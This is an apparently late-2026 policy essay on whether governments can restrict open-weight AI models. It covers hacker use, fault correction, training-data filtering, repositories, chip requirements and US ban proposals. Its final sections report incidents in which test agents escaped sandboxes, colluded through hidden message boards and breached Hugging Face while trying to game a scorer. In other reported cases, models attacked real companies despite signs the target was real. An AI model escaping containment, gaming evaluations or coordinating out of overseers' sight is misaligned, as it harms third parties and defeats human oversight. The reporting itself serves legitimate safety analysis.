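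This argument is partly about safeguards rather than weights, since a hosted DeepSeek model that rarely refused anything would attract many of the same hackers. The researchers also mentioned that hackers can customise DeepSeek's models and run them cheaply, and those advantages have more to do with publication. For the largest models, though, price is a disadvantage. TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. Tse and colleagues similarly expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

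Attackers in the same investigations also used closed models. NDTV reports that a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. Safeguards and monitoring did not prevent either use.

For comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a smaller campaign, in which a hacker in Zhuhai had a DeepSeek model search for weaknesses and attack them. All three autonomous attempts it lists failed. The hacker got further by hand and stole some data, but did not fully compromise any of the intended targets. He had also briefly tested Western AI tools. His campaign was observed in May, five months before Vapor Panda's, and the contrast between the two may be due as much to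 better-organised attackers as to better models.

A user whose account is closed can come back. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who documented a market in resold access to Claude at as little as a tenth of the official price. If Anthropic closes one reseller's account, that reseller's customers can go to another. But Anthropic still receives their requests, even when it doesn't know who wrote them, and its filters can still block them. A hacker running downloaded weights avoids both the account check and the filter.

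### Correcting a fault

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Casper and colleagues report that outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Users did not have to install anything, and most probably never knew which version they had been using.

OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss. The larger model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old one would keep running wherever they didn't. Tse and colleagues add that a large share of AI products are built on a few open models, so one uncorrected flaw can appear in many products at once.

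Some users prefer a model that nobody else can alter. A host can update its model in the middle of a customer's project and change how it behaves, and the customer usually can't refuse the update forever. A laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment exactly, or a company that has spent months testing one version, has good reason to keep its own copy of the weights, though it then has to watch for faults itself.

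### Undoing a release

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter. No order could have taken Kimi K3 offline once its weights were public. Ordinary software has the same problem. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

Withdrawing an open-weight model still helps, because Casper and colleagues note that it becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it. People who never downloaded the model or can't afford to run it lose access. A determined attacker who has a copy and enough computing power can still run it.

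This difference affects how sure a developer has to be before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models act on signs of danger earlier than developers of closed ones.

Testing can't rule out that a model has dangerous abilities. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, telling Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could allow a dangerous ability to go unnoticed. If the model is hosted, the developer may still discover the ability after release and block it, and a publication ban or delay preserves that chance.

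### Leaving less to recover

Developers might be able to publish a model's weights more safely if the model lacked dangerous knowledge, because removing its refusals would then reveal little.

The simplest method is to filter the training data. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns from them. Casper and colleagues explain that the timing matters because models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers have found it hard to remove knowledge afterwards.

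Tests of filtering training data have given mixed results. Two research teams found in 2025 that it significantly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological weapons. One team, which included O'Brien, used a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that a form of filtering was ineffective when Wallace and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

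Filtering generally seems to last longest when the developer removes a whole area of science, and to work less well against a narrow topic or a general tendency such as producing abusive text. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without material on security holes would be poorly suited to helping defenders find them in their own software.

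A model trained on filtered data might still work out a dangerous fact from harmless documents. Someone who has the weights can also train the missing material back in, or connect the model to the web so it can look the material up. Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use.

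In tamper-resistant training, the developer trains the model so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harm take more data, time and money. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the work onerous. That would help against someone with a free tool and ten minutes, but much less if one well-funded group did the work and put the altered model online, since nobody else would have to repeat it.

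With modular training, a developer tries to confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a separate part of the model. The developer could then leave that part out of the published weights and keep it for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. In a July 2026 Anthropic post, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and the software company AE Studio. He said it might be a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but gave no results.

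Modular training could fail if some of the knowledge the developer means to withhold ends up in the published parts, or if a user can retrain what is missing. Users might also be able to retrain the cyber abilities that Tencent and Moonshot reduced before publishing their models. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would be a suitable test for all of these methods, because it measures what a capable attacker can get out of the weights rather than how the model behaves when first downloaded.

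### What people gain from having the weights

The lack of an outside host is also the main attraction for legitimate users. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. A host may keep conversations to look for misuse, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. A downloaded model also works in places with poor internet connections, and no foreign government can switch it off overnight. That last argument became more persuasive in Europe after the June order.

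Users can adapt a downloaded model as far as their skill and equipment allow. Tse and colleagues cite adaptation for languages with little training data and for specialised professional work, which large developers may not find profitable. Fine-tuning through a host is more limited because the host decides which models users can fine-tune and what changes they can make, and it can end the service.

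Published weights lower prices even for people who never download them, because companies hosting the same model have to compete for customers. TechRadar reports that hosts charge less for Chinese open models than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their own.

A ban that removed this competition would affect start-ups. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues against banning Chinese open models and cites a 22 July letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models to power their products. The survey came from people campaigning against a ban and doesn't represent American business as a whole, but it suggests that many small companies would have to change suppliers or pay more.

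Amodei, whose company competes with these models, partly agrees. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because users pay only for the computing power needed to run them.

Some safety research also needs the weights. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, and an API that returns only text doesn't show them. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Published weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. The Financial Times was able to test how easily Llama's safeguards could be removed because Meta had published the weights, whereas an outsider has to ask the developer to run the same test on a closed model.

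Researchers could keep some of this under a publication ban if the law allowed gated downloads. A university with a good reputation would probably get access, but a graduate student in a country without an AI institute, or someone whose work embarrasses the developer, might not. Even with open weights, researchers can't reproduce the training without the data and code.

The best-known example of defensive use came in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Atlantic Council's commentary, which relies on preliminary accounts, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so the company analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. An investigator's questions about malicious code can be hard for a filter to distinguish from an attacker's.

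Hugging Face needed a model without a filter, and the lack of a filter is also what makes a downloaded model useful to hackers. This single case doesn't show that only published weights would have worked. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their models for advanced security work, so a company that had already registered might have avoided the problem, though a company in the middle of an attack has little time to apply.

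### Does openness favour attackers or defenders?

American technology companies made the general case for openness on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers', and that more people will find and repair security holes if more people have the models. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

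Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would achieve little, since the people likely to cause harm are not legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and several other signatories sell hosting, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

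Biology is Amodei's main example. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, which was exceptionally fast but still had to get through testing, manufacturing and distribution. Giving everyone a better model speeds up vaccine design but does much less to speed up those later steps.

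The letter's security argument is about software and doesn't discuss biology, where defenders can't act nearly as fast. A software developer can use a model to find a security hole, then write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days. But attackers have an advantage, Zhang explains, because they need only one overlooked hole, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders also hesitate to use unreliable AI tools on important systems. Zhang cites an early poll of experts which suggests that attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term.

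Defenders also have to install repairs. Attackers can use a new model the day it appears, but many organisations take months or years to change their systems. Vapor Panda got into the mail system of a Greek government body with authentication keys from a 2022 file. Apparently nobody had changed the keys in the four years since. The defenders could have done so without a frontier model, though a good model might have reminded them.

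On biology, Amodei's argument seems the stronger one, provided that a model can give the help he fears. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That does not show that the models give such help. Researchers could learn more from a controlled trial in which some novices get a model without safeguards, others get only the internet, and both groups attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need skills similar to those used in weapons development. A large difference in success would support Amodei. If both groups failed at the same practical steps, his fear would look premature for that model, but not necessarily for later ones.

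For software, researchers could give attackers and defenders the same model and measure how quickly the attackers break in and the defenders install patches. They should include badly run organisations, because attackers target them. They would also need records of real incidents showing which model an attacker used and whether it was downloaded or hosted. The published accounts of Vapor Panda's campaign lack that last detail, which a host could often supply by checking its logs.

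The signatories show that defenders need capable models, but defenders could still use hosted models under a publication ban. The ban would weaken them only where hosted access is too restricted, too slow, too expensive or too exposed to outsiders, as Hugging Face found. A government considering a ban therefore needs to compare the two kinds of access. A trial could give one group of defenders the weights and another group approved access through a host, and have both investigate the same simulated attack. If the second group did as well as the first, the defensive case against a publication ban would be much weaker. If the host's filters kept stopping the second group's work, the government would need to fix approved access before banning anything.

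## What can still be stopped once the weights are public?

A government that doesn't stop the first upload can't get the weights back, but it can still make them harder to find and to run. Most people who use an open-weight model get it through a company, and the government can give that company orders. How much this achieves depends mostly on how many people already have copies and how large a computer the model needs.

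### Repositories and mirrors

The simplest order would require the repository to remove the model. Hugging Face, an American company, can take down a model's page in minutes, after which nobody else can download the file there. Earlier removals suggest that copies soon turn up elsewhere.

In April 2024 a group of Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it soon afterwards because they had missed a required test for abusive output. Users who had downloaded it uploaded it again from their own accounts. In August 2024 Runway, which helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleted version 1.5 of it from Hugging Face. Another account on the same site then offered a copy as a replacement.

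The first Llama model spread without any repository after somebody leaked its weights in March 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but BitTorrent has no central server from which to remove a file. A government can order websites to delete links to the file, and it can prosecute people who share it, but the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it.

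Nobody seems to have counted the surviving copies in any of these cases, and a good count would be hard to make. A repository can count downloads, but one person may download a model many times or share a single download with a hundred colleagues. Removal didn't eliminate the models, but it's unclear how many people gave up when the official page disappeared, and the number could be large.

A repository could look for new uploads of a banned model by comparing digital fingerprints. This finds exact copies, but changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint.

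Repositories in other countries also limit what one government can stop. Kimi K3's data sheet on Hugging Face also links to ModelScope, a repository that Alibaba runs in China. The US government could close the Hugging Face page but would have no power over the ModelScope page. The Chinese government could order Moonshot to delete both pages, but not the copies that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face.

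### Altered versions

Users also upload modified models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes thousands of versions on Hugging Face without the original safeguards, hundreds of them made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each has its own name and page, so a government that bans a model has to decide whether the ban also covers its modified versions.

According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, section 1651 of the US Senate's defence bill for 2027 would cover "derivative models", defined as those that derive substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Lawyers could dispute what "substantially" means. For example, a company might spend more on further training a Chinese model than the original developer spent on it, and reasonably consider the result its own.

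Officials would also have to find out which model a product is built on. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, launched a model called Composer 2. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* recounts that within a day a developer examining its traffic found an identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5", and that Cursor later confirmed it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that configuration files for Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some government funding, showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

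Neither company had hidden the evidence very well. If using the original model were illegal, a company would presumably change the names. An investigator who had both files could still identify the original by comparing the weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Distillation is much harder to prove this way because the new model has its own weights, so the investigator would need the developer's training records.

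### Hosts, companies and individuals

A government can order commercial hosts to stop serving a model, and they are easier to find than copies of the weights because they advertise. On the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers of the model (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Hosts of Chinese models range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

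Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot some control over the larger hosts too. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the weights commercially if its corporate group earns more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot should therefore know who its larger lawful hosts are. The Chinese government could order Moonshot to refuse new agreements, though Moonshot might have to sue a foreign host that offered the model without one.

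Customers who lose their host can look for another abroad, or rent a server and run the weights themselves. A cloud company that rents out an empty server normally doesn't know which model the customer puts on it. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to make cloud companies ask customers what they run, and perhaps inspect the servers. Many businesses would object to inspections because they keep confidential data on the servers they rent.

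Companies running a model privately are harder to find, though large ones would mostly obey an order. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to use Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis because they are much cheaper, and to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider. A company like DoorDash has more lawyers, auditors and employees who might report a breach than a five-person start-up does.

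A government could make it a crime for individuals to possess the weights. To enforce the ban, police would have to search people's computers or wait until someone used the model in a way that drew attention. Many private copies would remain.

### How many chips a model needs

A copy is only useful to someone who can run it. The size of the file sets a minimum:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

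Developers can store each weight with more or fewer bits, much like writing a number with more or fewer decimal places. The table applies the formula to a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and to the smaller gpt-oss model, with about 21 billion. It counts only the memory for the weights.

| | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| **2.8 trillion weights** | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
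| Nvidia H100 chips (80 GB each) | 35 | 18 |
| Nvidia B200 chips (192 GB each) | 15 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 chips (288 GB each) | 10 | 5 |
| **21 billion weights** | 21 GB | 10.5 GB |
| Suitable machine | Laptop with 32 GB of memory | Laptop with 16 GB of memory |

Moonshot's published file for Kimi K3 is 1,560 GB, which is 24 GB too large for a standard server with eight B200 chips and 1,536 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 1,400 GB, but the format also stores a shared scaling number for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1,490 GB. Moonshot probably stored some parts of the model more precisely, which would account for the rest. A server also needs memory for the conversations it is processing, and vLLM's engineers put the practical minimum at 16 B200 chips.

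A commenter on Hugging Face estimated that the 35 H100 chips needed for the 8-bit version would cost between $875,000 and $1.4 million. The published file would need 20 chips for the weights alone, or $500,000 to $800,000 at the same price per chip. This is one stranger's estimate, but it is probably close enough to show who can afford to own the hardware. A bank or a state intelligence service can, while a student or a small criminal group would almost certainly have to rent it.

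An order to hosts and cloud companies can therefore cut off most users of a model this large, even if thousands of them have the file on a disk. It would do almost nothing to stop people using the 21-billion-weight model. At one gigabit per second, the 4-bit version downloads in under a minute and a half, and after that whoever has it can run it without any company's help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an even smaller model that runs on a phone without a signal, which East African farmers use to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

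Compression makes large models easier to run privately. *Kimi K2.5*, by quochuydev, lists versions of that one-trillion-weight model at 1.09 TB and about 247 GB, with the smaller one using fewer than two bits per weight. If Kimi K3 were compressed to the same number of bits per weight, it would take up about 690 GB, which would fit on four B200 chips or on two desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. It would run more slowly on the desktops, and on either hardware it would make more mistakes than the uncompressed model because rounding the weights so heavily loses information.

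Models with milder compression are already good enough for serious work. Hugging Face used Nvidia's compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

Distillation can shrink a model much further. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 has 671 billion weights. The smallest of the six has 1.5 billion, which take up less than a gigabyte at 4 bits each. This small model is far weaker than R1, so a ban on hosting R1 would still deprive people of abilities the small model lacks. But if the government is worried about one particular skill, officials would have to test whether that skill survives distillation.

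### The restrictions on DeepSeek's app

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's own service in 2025 but not its model weights. Italy acted first. In January its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data the chatbot collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the service replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

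South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended in mid-February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed some of its practices. Australia and Taiwan barred only government bodies from using DeepSeek. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful, leaving the companies to decide whether to remove it in Germany.

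Throughout all this, anyone in Italy or South Korea could download R1 from Hugging Face. They could also use it through Microsoft's cloud service, which had added R1 on 29 January, the day before the Italian order.

Closing DeepSeek's app largely addressed the privacy regulators' objection, which was that the service sent personal data to China. People who run R1 on their own computers send no data there. The same order would have done almost nothing to stop someone who wanted R1's help in writing malware, because they could get that help by running the weights themselves.

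### What Washington considered

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, and of using servers with restricted Nvidia chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot had attributed the model's gains to changes in its architecture and denied that they came from distillation. Even Dean Ball, a senior employee of OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

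Officials and members of Congress discussed several measures, some of which the administration had first considered in 2025.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all Chinese open-weight models | American repositories, hosts and users | Private copies, and supply from other countries |
| Ban on named models | The same, for those models only | Other Chinese models, and new ones until officials name them |
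| Sanctions or trade blacklisting | Anyone under US law who deals with the developer | Uses of the weights that involve no dealings with the developer |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that offer the models | Private use and foreign hosts |
| Ban on government use | Agencies and perhaps their contractors | Most private business |

The White House preferred bans on named models to a general ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A narrow ban spares harmless models, but officials would have to keep the list up to date and decide whether a ban on Kimi K3 also covers its next version and the many altered versions.

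The blacklist under discussion was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence. The list formally controls what Americans send to the developer, and an American who downloads a public file sends Moonshot nothing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes listing as effectively cutting off American access to the models, which may be how companies would react.

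Treasury sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said were "on the table", could do more because they can forbid all dealings with a company. A large American host that needs an agreement with Moonshot under Kimi K3's licence could then not lawfully make one. A small start-up below the revenue limit could argue that it had no dealings with Moonshot. Sanctions might therefore remove the model from the biggest clouds but leave many smaller users unaffected, unless the legal exemption for informational materials blocked the sanctions.

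Liability would deter hosts by exposing them to the cost of a breach. In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. No host could honestly give that guarantee. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July arguing for tighter restrictions, Senator Tom Cotton wrote that Chinese weights might contain backdoors (hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal) and that audits give only limited assurance (Cotton, 2026). If he is right about audits, a careful host would stop offering the models and the order would work much like a ban, though a host with little money to lose might carry on.

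### Whom a ban would reach

MacCarthy (2026) argues that such bans can work in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press. He would ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. Critics reply that people abroad would just download the weights. MacCarthy answers that those people would have to download them from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach those companies. He expects outlawed models to move to the darker parts of the internet, where most businesses and ordinary users wouldn't go.

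MacCarthy compares this with bans on guns and on child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them. The second comparison is better, because those images are also files that anyone can copy. Laws have kept them off mainstream services without eliminating them. MacCarthy doesn't mention that a person who illegally gets a model the size of Kimi K3 still needs a rack of expensive chips to run it, which strengthens his argument. The argument is much weaker for a model that fits on a laptop.

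MacCarthy accepts that facilities outside American jurisdiction are a gap. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow risks such as biological weapons, with access to the American market as an incentive. This might work for models that both governments fear, but China seems less likely to help enforce a ban meant to punish Moonshot for distillation.

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei objected that attackers are seldom legitimate American businesses. He is right about a ban on use, since an insurance company that stops using Qwen would not have used it to attack anyone. But MacCarthy mostly discusses a ban on supply. Repositories and cloud companies serve criminals along with everyone else, often without knowing it, so ordering them to stop supplying a model could inconvenience some of the attackers Amodei worries about.

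Amodei would rather restrict chip sales to China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Only the tests would directly keep a dangerous model from being published, and he says they would need to be global to be effective. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. That could be consistent with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, since the restrictions could be narrower than a ban.

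The start-ups behind the 22 July letter, which call themselves the Little Tech Association, argued that a ban would hurt them while the technology kept spreading elsewhere. They cited a Y Combinator survey. Exame's *Imposto sobre IA* (2026) reports that nearly half of the companies that answered it ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mostly through American providers or on their own hardware.

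Nobody has independently checked the survey's figure, and it covers open-weight models in general, so it doesn't show how many companies a ban on Chinese ones would affect. Cotton's letter cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless many start-ups use Chinese models only for minor tasks, or the samples were very different. Still, if the survey is roughly right about American providers, many of these companies get their models in a way that an American order could stop.

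A company that uses a Chinese model could switch to an American open-weight one, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open or Reflection AI's Beam, which has 501 billion weights and has been available since October. The company would have to test its product again and would lose any fine-tuning it had done on the Chinese model. Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, was therefore probably exaggerating when he predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die", according to Financial Express' *Why Silicon Valley startups are fighting to keep Chinese AI models*.

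Moving to a closed model would usually cost more. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a widely used index. At those prices, a company that switched would pay about two-thirds more for the same amount of text. That increase could make a start-up unprofitable if running models is its main expense.

The association's letter accepted stricter rules for Chinese-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure, as long as hosting or fine-tuning public weights in the United States didn't by itself trigger them.

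### What the government adopted

None of the broad measures had become law by mid-October 2026. Zhou found that the administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Before the July dispute, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

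Restrictions on government use had gone furthest. By the time of Cotton's letter, the Defense Department had barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, and other agencies had blocked it internally. Section 1651 would extend the Defense Department's ban to models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. A separate House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop all federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Both were still proposals in mid-October.

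Such rules can affect companies that never deal with the government directly. A software maker that hopes to win a federal contract one day has a reason to avoid Chinese models now, and so do its suppliers, but the rules give hackers no reason to avoid those models.

The government did adopt a rule about computing power, which took effect on 19 November and is close to what Amodei had recommended. It covers certain data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule doesn't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, but it may delay the next model. VOA reports, citing a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, that losing all its overseas computing power could increase the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Moonshot may not lose all of it, because some existing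 data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

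## What would continue under both bans?

A developer under both bans can still train a model, test it and let its own staff use it. The bans apply when the developer is about to give other people the weights or let them send requests to the model. The November rule on rented computing power applies earlier and may delay models that developers have not finished training.

The company's staff could still use the model to write software, run experiments, look for security holes or produce training data for its successor, even if nobody outside may use it. The company could also sell the results, such as an accounting program the model wrote, because customers who buy the program never send the model a request. A strictly worded order could cover such products, but an inspector usually can't tell from a program which model wrote it.

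The June order did restrict some internal use, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company's American staff could carry on.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their own work their models do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four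 to eight hours still needed human intervention.

The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies sell models to programmers, so large numbers are good advertising. A share of code also doesn't measure progress, because a researcher may spend longer deciding which experiment to run than writing the program for it.

Even if the true figures are half as large, a ban on release would leave a valuable use of the model in place. The ban would still slow the developer indirectly, because revenue from customers helps fund the next training run. A company with other income or government backing could manage without that revenue for longer.

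### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent (a copy of a model that can use tools and work through many steps) has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, or flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It had switched off the safeguards it applies for customers in order to measure the models' full abilities.

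Most of the harmful activity in the Hugging Face incident came from an internal OpenAI research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the research model as a prototype not intended for release.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, used it to reach the internet, and left messages for one another there, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages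 and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how the flags were obtained. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

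Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

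A publication ban would not have applied because OpenAI had not published the weights of either model. A service ban would have blocked customers' requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left OpenAI's own tests running, and the research model had no customers. OpenAI's arrangement with the White House limited who could buy access to GPT-5.6 but not what OpenAI did with it. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies under that arrangement on 26 June. On the same day, agents in an internal test gained administrator access to the package server.

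Customers were probably using a safer version than the testers were. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from that attack, so the system might do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

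The counts of agents and messages have better support because outsiders produced them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment and examined more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not check OpenAI's own account or its plans for preventing another attack.

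The attack gives a government some reason to consider a publication ban on models this capable. Someone who had the research model's weights could start a similar attack deliberately, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Few outsiders could afford to run tens of thousands of agents, but an attacker who chose an easier target might need far fewer.

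### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

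| Model | What it did | After signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation and continued |
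| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. Its models used an internet connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown flaw. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it had concluded about its surroundings. The internal research model, which was the newest, behaved best, but three unplanned incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

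Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that runs this many tests will still see failures. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so similar breaches could have gone unnoticed elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. A service ban might have prevented some of the cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

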